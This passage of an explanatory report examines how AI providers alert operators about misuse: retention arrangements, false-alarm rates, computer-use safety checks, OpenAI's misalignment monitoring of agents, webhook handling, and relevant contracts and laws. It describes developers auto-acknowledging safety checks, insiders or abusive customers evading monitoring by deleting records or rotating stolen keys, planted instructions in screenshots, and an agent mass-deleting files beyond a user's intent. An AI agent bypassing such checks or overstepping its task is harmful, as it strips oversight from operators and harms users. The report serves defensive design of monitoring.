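| Who holds the text | Anthropic or the cloud host | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, if it opts in |
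| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the host; eligible customers could add their own | The customer, in the August design | The customer, if it opts in |
| What the customer receives | A warning, if Anthropic sends one | A full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| What the provider learns | The text of flagged conversations | Category and severity | No text under automated review; Anthropic hasn't announced whether it gets a category |
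| Who investigates | Anthropic's approved reviewers, on its own platform | The customer | The customer |
| Who can suspend access | Anthropic or the host for the account, the customer for its own users | OpenAI for the account, the customer for its own users | The customer for its own users; the announcement describes no process for suspending the account |

### A thousand false alarms a day

Both new systems leave the investigating to the customer, which could be a lot of work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bank sends a million requests a day, 10 of them harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On a typical day it catches 9 or 10 harmful requests and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. It also misses a harmful request about every other day.

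This detector wrongly flags harmless requests a tenth as often as the one in the first section's example, but its alerts are no more reliable because harmful requests are also ten times rarer. For half its alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

If an analyst needs ten minutes to find and read each conversation, 1,010 alerts take about 168 hours. At seven hours of reading per shift, that requires 24 analysts every day, including weekends, or about 34 employees working five days a week. Three people could get through the queue if they spent one minute on each alert, but they would probably miss the real attacks after dismissing hundreds of similar alerts. Even an alert that arrives quickly, such as by webhook, waits until someone reads it.

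The stored records that reveal patterns can also reduce the number of alerts to review. Suppose the bank has 50,000 users and the system opens a case only when it has flagged the same user three times in one day. If the 1,000 false flags fell at random, only about one user every two weeks would receive three. A single attacker who sent all 10 harmful requests would almost certainly reach three. The bank would review a handful of cases a month instead of a thousand alerts a day.

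Actual false alarms would cluster more than this. The bank's own security testers would set off the detector every working day, and its fraud team might too. The bank could configure the system to allow for these alerts, but then a tester who turned dishonest would be hard to detect. Requiring three flags would also miss ten employees who each send one harmful request. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no error rates when they announced their systems, so a customer couldn't tell from the announcements whether to hire one analyst or thirty.

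Anthropic designed EFS in consultation with organizations that can afford analysts. It consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and a group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo. Banks like these already have security teams that monitor employees, and many of the banks wanted the alerts. A regional hospital with two security staff may want ZDR just as much but have nobody to review the alerts. Having Anthropic review them might have suited that hospital better, if the hospital's lawyers had allowed it.

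Moving the queue to customers may also slow improvements to the detector. When Anthropic's employees read the flagged conversations, Anthropic pays for the time spent on false alarms and learns which alerts were false. If the bank's employees read them instead, the bank pays for that time. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't use the content to train its classifiers, which customers will welcome, but this means Anthropic may never learn that an alert was wrong unless the bank reports it, and a busy bank has little reason to do so.

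### A stolen key, a malicious employee and an abusive customer

If a thief is using the bank's API key to attack the hospital, the bank can cancel the key within minutes of being alerted. It can also check whether the requests came from its own network, which a provider may not be able to tell. EFS looks specifically for signs of stolen credentials. With PSP, OpenAI might suspend the whole account before the bank has read its alert, which would also stop the thief but halt the bank's legitimate work.

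The thief can make detection harder by rotating among keys stolen from several companies, as the hacktivist who attacked European political parties did. If ten companies each keep their own records under their own keys, each holds records of about a tenth of the campaign, and that tenth may look harmless. Both providers say their systems detect misuse across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether the detector can combine records from different customers. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic held the records of all its direct customers and could at least have tried to combine them.

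Suppose instead that the person attacking the hospital is a programmer at the bank. The bank can look up the programmer's name, job and manager. If the programmer is a security tester with a contract from the hospital, the bank can close the case with one phone call. Otherwise it can suspend the programmer's access to both the model and the bank's own systems, which no provider could do.

This works unless the programmer controls the monitoring. At a small company, the person who set up the AI agents may also manage the storage and be the only one who receives the alerts. That person could delete the Safety Case along with the conversation. A company can prevent this by sending the alerts to someone who doesn't run the agents and keeping the audit log where the people who run them can't edit it. EFS lets customers set up access rules and audit logs, but it can't ensure that a customer has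 a second person to check them.

An abusive customer is much harder to deal with. If the company behind a network of fake dating apps got access to EFS, a Safety Case would tip off the fraudsters, just as a warning email would. The provider's staff can't read the conversations, so people outside the company might never find out what it was doing.

A customer that controls the storage could also interfere with the records by withdrawing the decryption key or deleting a day of records, which would leave the detector with nothing to analyze. A provider could suspend the account over missing records, which it could detect by comparing the number of requests its servers processed with what arrived in storage. However, a storage fault could create the same gap in an honest customer's records.

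Both providers first try to screen out such customers. Anthropic checks an organization's eligibility before giving it EFS, and OpenAI requires approval for ZDR and imposes contractual duties. A fake dating company would probably fail a serious check, but an honest company can pass and then change owners a year later, and some frauds look respectable for a long time.

OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert, so it can suspend a customer that ignores them. Under what it calls Safety Retention, it can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a particular customer on particular models, keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read it. It can do this when "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". These two defenses answer most of the objection, because a dishonest customer can't rely on permanent secrecy.

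However, OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a fraudster time to clean up or leave. An honest customer needs that notice, because it may have promised its own clients that nobody at OpenAI would read their files. OpenAI could reduce the problem by suspending the account on the day it sends the notice, but that risks cutting off an innocent company.

Anthropic's announcement of EFS describes nothing equivalent, though some exception may exist. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Scott DePasquale, who heads the banks' group, as saying that its members helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", which suggests that such conditions exist. Anthropic's classifiers can still refuse individual requests as they arrive, whoever holds the records. This would more reliably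 stop a customer from getting instructions for a weapon than from writing affectionate messages for a fake dating profile.

### When a software company resells the model to a bank

The provider's customer is often a software company rather than the bank. Suppose such a company sells the bank a research assistant built on Claude. The software company has the Anthropic account and pays for it, but the bank employs the users, holds the confidential documents and answers to regulators. One of the bank's analysts starts using the assistant to prepare an attack on the hospital.

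If the alert goes to the software company, the person who receives it may know only that the request came from user 4,812 at that bank. The software company would have to work out which bank employee to call, and its contract may prohibit its staff from opening the conversation. If it serves 40 banks, its security team has to handle alerts from all of them without being able to judge any of the cases. The analyst can keep working in the meantime.

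An alert sent straight to the bank reaches the people who can identify the analyst. But the provider can tell which requests belong to that bank only if the software company labels every request correctly and directs each bank's records to separate storage. The software company also needs to know that something is wrong, because if the provider suspended its account, the other 39 banks would be cut off too.

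Anthropic hadn't settled this when it announced EFS in September. It said it was "also working to support third-party offerings" that serve eligible customers. The statements it published from software companies suggest different answers. Snowflake, which sells data software, wrote that data stays in "the customer's environment, under keys they control", which suggests the bank would keep the records. Cognition, which makes coding agents, wrote that customer data and identities "never leave our side", which seems to mean the software company would keep them.

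The most sensible arrangement would be to send the full alert to the bank, and only the category, the severity and the bank's name to the software company. The bank could then deal with its analyst. The software company could call if a day passed without a reply, and suspend the bank's access if the bank turned out to be the abuser. This requires the software company to be honest, and the reseller in the chikungunya case was not. A reseller that hides its customers from Anthropic won't label their requests, so any alert would go to the reseller alone.

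## Since September 2026: alerts sent to the operator's own systems

An agent may already have sent an email or emptied a folder by the time an analyst at a bank opens an alert about it. In 2025 OpenAI and Google began attaching some warnings to the agent's next proposed action, so that the operator's software could ask a person before carrying it out.

### Safety checks before an action

A computer-use tool lets a model operate a browser or a desktop. The model receives a screenshot and proposes an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The operator's software performs the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Because the model can't perform actions itself, the operator's software can stop any action before it happens.

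OpenAI ran one such agent itself, a browser assistant called Operator. The *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the agent's safeguards. Developers who built their own agents through an API had to build those prompts too. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* shows how the warnings reached them.

If a check finds a problem, the model's next proposed action arrives with an entry in a field called `pending_safety_checks`. The entry has an ID, a message and one of three codes. `malicious_instructions` means the screenshot may contain text planted to redirect the model, `irrelevant_domain` means the website seems unrelated to the task, and `sensitive_domain` means the site is sensitive. The last two checks need the page's address, so if the operator leaves it out of its requests, only the check for planted instructions can run.

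To continue, the operator's software copies the entry into `acknowledged_safety_checks` in its next request. Microsoft tells operators to have the end user confirm the action first and, on sensitive sites, to make sure the user is watching. But the API receives only the copied entry, which a program can send without asking anyone.

Microsoft's sample code asks the user, performs the click, and only then sends the acknowledgement, along with a screenshot of the result. The API can stop the task if the acknowledgement is missing, but the click may already have happened. The check therefore prevents harm only if the operator's own code asks the user before clicking.

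Some developers treated the checks as errors to bypass. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked how to make an agent that was clicking icons in Windows ignore a recurring error about a missing acknowledgement. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* provides starter code that acknowledges every check automatically, but advises developers to change that setting before customers use the application. In *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, another developer reported that a task stalled because the model's reasoning summary mentioned confirming an action with the user, but the list of checks was empty, so there was nothing to acknowledge.

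Google uses a similar exchange for Gemini, but its built-in policies are mostly about what the action would do.

| | OpenAI's computer tool (2025 version) | Gemini's computer-use tool |
|---|---|---|
| Field with the warning | `pending_safety_checks` | `safety_decision` |
| What it contains | An ID, a code and a message | An explanation and a decision, such as `require_confirmation` |
| What sets it off | Planted instructions, irrelevant or sensitive websites | Actions such as payments, emails, new accounts and changes to data |
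| How the application replies | `acknowledged_safety_checks` | `safety_acknowledgement` |
| Who should confirm | The end user | The end user |

An operator can switch off some of Gemini's policies, although the model may still ask for confirmation. The operator can also turn on a scan of screenshots for planted instructions, which is off by default. Google's sample function for asking the user to confirm an action prints the explanation and then always returns `CONTINUE`. It is obviously a placeholder, but if a developer copied it unchanged, the agent could make payments without the user's approval.

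OpenAI's current sample code is safer by default because it stops when a safety check arrives. OpenAI tells developers to add an approval step only when their application can handle one. However, the same guide recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate a computer by writing scripts instead of proposing clicks. A script reaches the operator as an ordinary tool call, and OpenAI's sample code for this method doesn't look for pending safety checks. One script can also perform hundreds of actions. Warnings attached to proposed clicks are therefore less useful for newer agents than they were in 2025.

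### What misalignment monitoring covers

Misalignment monitoring is OpenAI's asynchronous review of an agent's reasoning and actions, whether or not the agent works one click at a time. It looks for signs that the agent misread its instructions while opening or transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. In these cases, the person harmed is often the user. OpenAI says a flag doesn't prove that the user broke a rule or that the agent did anything wrong.

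According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the system applies to its Astra models in ChatGPT, in Codex and through the API. For API customers, coverage depends on how the application sends its requests. The developer guide describes three cases:

| How the application calls the model | Does the monitor run? | Can OpenAI send an alert? | Can OpenAI stop the conversation? |
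|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with none of these | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No | No |

The Responses API is OpenAI's main interface for agents, and Chat Completions is an older one. The three features in the first row help a long task continue. Persisted reasoning carries the model's earlier reasoning into the next request, a WebSocket is a connection that stays open between requests, and compaction shortens a long history. If an application uses any of these features, OpenAI can recognize and block a new request that continues a conversation it has flagged. If the application uses none of them, the guide provides only for an alert, and the agent can continue.

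The help article describes narrower coverage, mentioning monitoring only for Responses API requests that use one of the three features. If that is correct, an operator in the second row gets no alerts. An operator whose agent handles important data has a good reason to use one of these features, because doing so removes the doubt about coverage and also lets OpenAI stop the conversation. Setting up a webhook doesn't turn on automatic stopping.

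Where an alert goes also depends on how the user signed in. If a programmer uses Codex with an API key, the alert goes to the webhook for that API project, and each project needs its own. If they sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, the alert is a separate event, `safety.org_alert.created`, and only a workspace owner can set up its webhook. Personal accounts have no such webhook. A security team that has set up only the API project webhooks could miss alerts about programmers who sign in through the workspace.

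### When OpenAI stops a conversation

If OpenAI blocks a request before the answer starts, the application gets an HTTP 403 error with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. OpenAI can also block a streamed answer partway through, so the application has to keep checking for errors after text starts to appear. The error's general type is `invalid_request_error`, which sounds like a programming mistake, and the code mentions a policy violation, although the flag doesn't establish that one occurred. Someone in customer support who saw only these labels might file a bug report or accuse the user of misconduct.

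OpenAI tells operators to stop sending actions from the conversation, keep the records, and show the error to whoever is responsible for the task. It also warns against retrying automatically. Many programs retry failed work by default, and one that restarted the task in a new conversation might repeat the same deletion before the monitor detected it.

API customers have fewer options than people using ChatGPT. When OpenAI pauses a chat in ChatGPT, the user can often open the findings, compare them with their request and let the agent continue. A conversation that OpenAI stops in the API can't resume, so after a false alarm the operator has to start again and work out which steps the agent had already finished. OpenAI suggests that operators build a screen where the end user can review the agent's actions, since the person who gave the instructions is usually the best judge of whether the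 agent followed them.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the tutoring company adds an agent that manages files for schools. A school administrator asks it to remove duplicate homework files from last year. The agent wrongly treats every early draft as a duplicate and writes a script that deletes 12,000 drafts. OpenAI's monitor flags the script, and OpenAI sends a `safety.alert.created` event to the web address the company registered.

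The message contains an alert ID but no details about the files or the concern. OpenAI's *Webhook Events* specifies that the message goes out when an "approved" alert is available, but doesn't explain who or what approves it. If a person does, the approval could delay the message by minutes or hours.

Anyone who discovers the company's web address could send it a fake alert, so the server first checks the message's signature. When the company created the webhook, OpenAI showed it a secret key once. OpenAI calculates the signature from the message and that key, and the company's server repeats the calculation with its own copy. The server has to use the exact text it received, because changing even a space would produce a different signature. If the company's software shuts down agents when an alert arrives, skipping this check would let a stranger shut them down with a fake alert.

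The server then has a few seconds to confirm receipt, so it should leave any slow work until afterwards. If it doesn't confirm, OpenAI keeps retrying for up to 72 hours, at increasing intervals. If the first wait were one minute and each wait were twice as long as the last (an invented schedule), the tenth retry would come about 17 hours after the first attempt and the eleventh about 34 hours after it. A server that broke down just before the alert and recovered 18 hours later would not receive it for another 16 hours. A server that stayed down for four days might never receive it.

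OpenAI occasionally sends the same event twice. Each delivery has a `webhook-id`, which the server can use to recognize a repeat and avoid opening two investigations.

To find out what happened, the company's software requests the alert from OpenAI, using an API key from the same project with permission to read alerts. The webhook message contains both an event ID and an alert ID, and the request must use the alert ID. Using the event ID may produce a "not found" error, but OpenAI can return the same error when the alert's record is missing or incomplete, so the company can't tell from the error alone whether its own code is at fault.

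OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* gives a sample record. The table also includes a field that OpenAI added later.

| Field | Sample value | What it tells the operator |
|---|---|---|
| `error_type` | `potentially_unintended_data_access` | The kind of concern. The other values are for data transfer, destructive activity and "other" |
| `reason` | "Potentially unintended data access." | The same category in words, or null |
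| `request_id` and `response_id` | `req_123` and `resp_123` | Which request and answer to look up |
| `model` | `gpt-6-astra` | Which model was running |
| `request_paused` | `true` | Whether OpenAI succeeded in registering a block |
| `detailed_explanation` | Not in the sample | A generated explanation, for some zero data retention (ZDR) alerts |

The record has no field for the end user. The company has to search its own logs for the request ID, find that the request came from the school administrator, and look up which files the script touched. If it never saved OpenAI's request IDs, it knows that one of its agents may have destroyed files but doesn't know whose.

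For ZDR requests, `reason` is null, but this loses little information because `reason` only puts `error_type` into words, and every alert has an `error_type`. Neither field describes what the agent did or why the monitor flagged it. By December, OpenAI's *Safety*, the reference page for these records, listed an optional `detailed_explanation` field. It is only "temporarily available" for eligible ZDR alerts, so operators who want to keep an explanation should save it when they retrieve the alert. They shouldn't rely on getting one, since OpenAI's help article still says the company can't explain in detail why it ended a ZDR chat.

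Finally, a human reviewer has to decide whether the agent did what the administrator wanted. The alert doesn't include the original request, the script or a list of the deleted files, so the reviewer has to get them from the company's records.

### Deleting 12,000 files before the alert arrives

In this timeline, with invented times, the script deletes 100 files a second.

| Time | What happens | Files deleted |
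|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The administrator asks the agent to remove duplicates | 0 |
| 14:00:40 | The model returns the script, and the company's server starts it | 0 |
| 14:01:40 | OpenAI's monitor flags the script, and OpenAI registers a block | 6,000 |
| 14:01:50 | The webhook reaches the company | 7,000 |
| 14:01:55 | The company's software retrieves the alert, which has `request_paused: true` | 7,500 |
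| 14:02:40 | The script finishes, the server sends the result to OpenAI, and the 403 error comes back | 12,000 |

At 14:01:55 the alert shows a pause while the company's server is still deleting 100 files a second. The block on OpenAI's systems stops the model from continuing the conversation, but the script runs on the company's server and doesn't contact OpenAI between deletions. So OpenAI tells operators to check the state of the task and the tool's own records. `request_paused: true` also doesn't confirm that the model has stopped writing its current answer.

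The error comes last because the company's server doesn't contact OpenAI until the script finishes. The webhook is therefore the faster warning for a long action like this one, but the error might come first in a series of short actions, since the server contacts OpenAI after each one. OpenAI tells operators to handle both the webhook and the error.

The company saves 4,500 files if its software kills the script as soon as it retrieves the alert, but none if the software instead emails an employee who reads the message at 14:20. Stopping automatically seems right here, because the company can easily resume a file cleanup if the alert was a false alarm. But stopping a payroll run or a database upgrade halfway may do more damage than letting it finish. The company has to decide before an alert arrives which kinds of task its software should stop automatically.

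Only the company can restore the drafts, and only if it keeps a backup or a recycle bin. It can also cancel queued actions. For example, the agent might have scheduled messages telling students that their old work was gone, and OpenAI's block wouldn't remove those messages from the company's mail system.

The most reliable protection is to ask before deleting anything. OpenAI advises operators to get the user's confirmation immediately before every deletion, even if the user's original request mentioned deleting. Moving or renaming files needs no second confirmation if the user clearly asked for it. So the agent could move the supposed duplicates into a holding folder without interrupting the administrator, then ask once before emptying it. If that request gave the number of files and showed a few of them, the administrator would have a good chance of noticing that they were drafts.

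The company has to build this rule into the function that deletes files. An instruction to the model isn't enough, because the model may misread it. Asking someone to approve the whole script isn't much better, since few school administrators can read code. A deletion function that requires approval to delete more than 20 files would work however the agent wrote its script. The limit shouldn't be too low, though, because people who get a request for every file soon approve them all without reading them.

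### How fast the monitor works, and how often it raises an alert

OpenAI's guides to these alerts give no typical delivery time or error rates, although they warn that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. The closest available figures come from a similar system that OpenAI uses on its own coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that this system reviews an agent's work within 30 minutes after the agent finishes. If the tutoring company's alert took that long, it would arrive at about half past two, long after the last file had gone. The customers' system may well be faster, since OpenAI designed it to stop conversations. OpenAI said that reducing the delay could eventually let it check actions before they happen.

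In five months, the internal system monitored tens of millions of coding tasks. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them triggered by OpenAI staff deliberately testing it. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming by a model.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, far fewer than the bank's thousand a day, and one or two people could investigate them properly. The agents performed at least 20 million tasks, so there was at most one alert for every 20,000 tasks. At that rate, a company whose agents performed 2,000 tasks a day would get an alert about every ten days.

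The rate for customers could be quite different, because OpenAI's engineers know how to instruct a coding agent, while a school administrator may be much vaguer about which files count as duplicates. The 1,000 also leaves out anything below moderate severity. A low number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor catches most of the real problems, and the count doesn't measure that.

If alerts arrive only every few months, the employee who set up the webhook may have left by the time one comes, and the remaining staff may not know what to do. OpenAI lets operators send test events with sample data from the webhook settings page. A company could use one to check that an alert reaches someone who knows how to stop the agent, even on a weekend.

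### Notices about end users

OpenAI also sends operators notices about end users whom it has warned or deactivated for breaking its rules. These notices depend on safety identifiers. The events are `safety.warning_issued` and `safety.deactivation_issued`. As with an alert, the webhook contains only an ID, which the operator uses to retrieve a record that OpenAI calls a safety case. (It is unrelated to Anthropic's Safety Cases.)

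If OpenAI warned the student who kept asking the tutoring application about a toxic gas, the tutoring company's safety case would contain the student's code, the type of notice, the date and a field for the reason, which can be null. The company can match the code to the student and, if it has the school's details, speak to the teacher. This is a clear improvement on the warning emails of 2025, which left operators to guess which user was responsible.

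The record doesn't identify the requests that led to the warning, so the company has to read the student's recent conversations to find them. An alert about an agent identifies the request but not the user. An operator that saves the user's code next to OpenAI's request ID can investigate both kinds of notice without much searching.

The warning goes to the company, which decides whether to tell the student. OpenAI suggests sending the notices to the people who handle investigations or customer support. This is especially important for warnings, because OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier. If the student is innocent, the company's best chance to explain the chemistry assignment is before the block.

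A dishonest operator can use the notices too. The company behind the fake dating apps would learn within seconds that OpenAI had warned one of its accounts, and could give that account a new code before the old one stopped working.

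## What contracts and laws require of each company

OpenAI chose to send operators notices about their end users. None of the main contracts and laws that apply to a business like the tutoring company clearly requires a platform to tell an operator about harmful use it has detected, but several require the operator to act once it knows about that use.

| Contract or law | Must the platform tell the operator? | Must the operator act? |
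|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's services agreement | Only before a suspension, with "reasonable efforts" | Yes, it must not permit violations, and OpenAI can ask it to suspend a user |
| Anthropic's commercial terms | Only about a suspension, with reasonable efforts | Yes, it must keep its users within the usage policy |
| AWS's customer agreement | Only when AWS suspends access | Yes, it must suspend a user it knows has caused a violation |
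| EU AI Act | Not about individual users | Since December 2, 2026 for certain sexual images; otherwise mainly from December 2027 |
| California's SB 243 | No | Yes, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | No | Yes, it must report material it knows about |

### Contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the operator responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through its application. The operator must not let users break the law or OpenAI's policies, or let minors use the service without a parent's or guardian's consent. So the tutoring company is responsible when the sixteen-year-old keeps asking about a toxic gas, and it needed a parent's or guardian's consent before the student started using the service. The section on customers' obligations doesn't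 require operators to monitor their users, but an operator that never does can't know whether it is meeting these obligations.

OpenAI promises much less in return. If a user breaks the agreement, OpenAI may ask the operator to suspend that user's account, and may suspend it directly if the operator is slow. Before suspending the operator's whole service, OpenAI will make "reasonable efforts" to give notice, unless it needs to act at once. The sections on suspension and termination don't require OpenAI to tell the operator about anything less serious, such as a classifier flag on the student that OpenAI has decided not to act on yet. The operator, by contrast, must promptly tell OpenAI about unauthorized access to its account, such as a stolen key.

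The agreement also requires the operator to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering damages and legal costs if someone sues OpenAI over the operator's application. Most liability is limited to what the operator paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months, but this limit doesn't apply to indemnities. Suppose the tutoring company pays OpenAI $60,000 a year, and an injured student's family wins $2 million from OpenAI (both figures are invented). If a court enforced the clause as written, OpenAI could recover the full $2 million from the tutoring company. If OpenAI wrongly suspended the tutor during exams, the company could normally recover no more than $60,000, and nothing for lost profits.

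OpenAI gives operators with zero data retention (ZDR) an explicit extra responsibility to ensure that their users follow its policies and to carry out any moderation and reporting that the law requires. The same applies to operators with Modified Abuse Monitoring, a similar arrangement that keeps most customer content out of OpenAI's monitoring logs. This is reasonable, since OpenAI keeps less evidence about these customers' users. It also makes it hard for a ZDR customer to argue later that it relied on OpenAI to notice misuse.

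Anthropic's contracts are similar. Its *K12 terms*, which cover schools that buy Claude directly, require the school and its users to follow the usage policy. The school must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how it uses the service. The commercial terms cover a tutoring company that builds on Claude. Anthropic lets organizations build products for minors only if they add safeguards, and its guidelines list age checks, content moderation, and monitoring and reporting among them. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to telling the tutoring company to monitor its students' conversations.

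The June 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms requires the company to make reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension and excludes liability for any losses the suspension causes, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

AWS's customer agreement is the strictest about what an operator must do with a warning. An operator that learns an end user has caused a violation must immediately suspend that user's access. AWS can also suspend the operator "immediately upon notice". If AWS emails the tutoring company about the toxic gas questions, the company might trace them to the student. If the questions did break AWS's rules, the company must then suspend the student without waiting to ask the chemistry teacher. Most companies would probably ask anyway, and AWS would have trouble finding out.

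### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to a company's role and the risk of its system. The tutoring company is the "provider" of an AI system because it sells the tutor under its own name, and a school that uses the tutor is a "deployer". OpenAI is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model.

Most of the duties between these organizations apply only to high-risk systems. An AI tutor that just answers homework questions probably isn't high-risk, but it would become so if it graded students or assessed their learning to decide what they study next. A school that uses an ordinary chatbot to grade exams can also become a provider, with all the provider's duties. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* collects the rules on these changes of role.

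In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the duties. The table shows the duties as they stood in December 2026.

| Article | Who must inform whom | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | The supplier of a model or component gives the high-risk system's provider the information and help set out in a written agreement | No. From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules |
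| 26 | The school tells the tutoring company and the authorities about risks and serious incidents | No. Same dates |
| 53 | The model's developer gives documentation to companies that build on the model, and to authorities on request | Yes, since August 2025 |
| 55 | The developer of a model with systemic risk reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025 |
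| 73 | The tutoring company reports serious incidents to the authorities | Formally since August 2026, but probably with no practical effect until December 2027 |

Article 73 took effect with most of the Act in August 2026, under the timetable in *Article 113*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the tutoring company probably has nothing to report under Article 73 yet.

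The delay could last much longer for existing products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified. A grading tutor launched in 2026 and never substantially modified could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely in private schools and until August 2030 in state schools.

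*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, points out that the duties on general-purpose models stayed the same. But those duties do little to help an operator that needs a warning. Article 53 requires documents that describe what the model can do and where it fails. These might help the tutoring company choose its filters, but they don't cover a particular student's behavior.

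Article 55 covers actual events, but it requires reporting them to the authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes this duty as separate from the one on high-risk systems. If OpenAI learned that its model had helped someone on the tutoring application poison a classmate, Article 55 could require it to report this to the AI Office, but would not require it to tell the tutoring company.

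The threshold for a "serious incident" is also high. The term covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A student who has obtained instructions for a toxic gas but hasn't made any has not caused one. These duties help authorities learn from harm after it happens, so they can't replace an early warning.

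Once the high-risk rules apply, schools will have the clearest duty to act. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a school to monitor the system. If the school has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the authorities and either the tutoring company or the distributor. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the company, then the authorities. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

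The tutoring company would then normally have up to 15 days to report, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the school takes over the company's reporting duties if the company hasn't replied within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). A small tutoring company with nobody on call at weekends could easily miss that deadline.

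Article 25 is the most promising place for a future duty to warn operators. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system will need a written agreement with the system's provider about the information and technical help it will give. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The tutoring company could ask OpenAI to put safety alerts in that agreement, but the Act doesn't mention such alerts, and a small customer has little bargaining power.

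Article 25 also covers a company whose AI system someone else turns into a high-risk one. The company must disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes unless it has clearly specified in advance that customers may not turn the system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will presumably specify this.

The strongest reason in the Act to respond to a warning is a ban that the Omnibus added, which took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems built for other purposes if they lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical modification. The safeguards must prevent the images and "correct observed or reported misuse".

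If the tutoring company added image generation and ignored a warning from OpenAI that students were using it to undress classmates in photographs, its application could become illegal to sell. For a small company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower. But the ban doesn't require OpenAI to send the warning. The regulation's introduction suggests only that companies that keep control of a system through a platform could track and report misuse, and it doesn't name who should receive the reports.

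### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to operators, which it defines as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. A model's developer therefore has duties under the law only if the developer also runs the application.

The operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details on its website. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year to the state's Office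 of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it made.

The tutoring application may fall outside the law, which defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A program that balances chemical equations probably doesn't meet that definition, but one that has a name and a personality, remembers that a student was upset last week and asks about it might. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service and technical assistance, but it doesn't list tutoring. A company that makes its tutor friendlier to keep students interested could therefore become subject to the law without noticing.

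If the law applies, the duty to refer a student begins when the student expresses suicidal thoughts, whether or not OpenAI detects them. The tutoring company couldn't defend itself by showing that it received no alert. It would need to detect these messages itself, perhaps with OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

The law requires the operator to tell the student about a crisis service, but not to tell a parent or teacher. If the allegations in the Raine complaint are true, a referral by itself may achieve little. The duty to prevent self-harm content is more demanding. A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, so families can enforce the law without waiting for the state.

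### Reporting child sexual abuse material

US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires companies that provide online communication, storage or processing services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. A company must report as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of the facts, but the law does not require it to search for the material. The law can apply to both OpenAI and the tutoring company, depending on what each one knows.

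Suppose a student uploads an abusive photograph to the tutor, and a reviewer at OpenAI confirms what it is. OpenAI has to report it, but the law doesn't require OpenAI to inform the tutoring company.

OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that reports include the suspect's account details, email address and phone number where available, the location, the sequence of events and enough of the conversation to explain the context. On the tutoring application, OpenAI may have only a code for the student, and the tutoring company, which can supply the name and school, may not know the photograph exists. The police would then have to identify the tutoring company from OpenAI's report and ask it for the records, while the student continued to use the tutor.

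There is sometimes a good reason not to tell the tutoring company. If the person who uploaded the photograph works there, telling the company could lead that person to destroy evidence. But if the company is clearly uninvolved, telling it promptly would let it preserve its records and make its own, more useful report.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to register with NCMEC and decide in advance who will review reports and who will handle urgent cases. It says only that safety identifiers "can help" with feedback about violations, and does not promise that developers will receive any.

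### How an alert can affect the operator's liability

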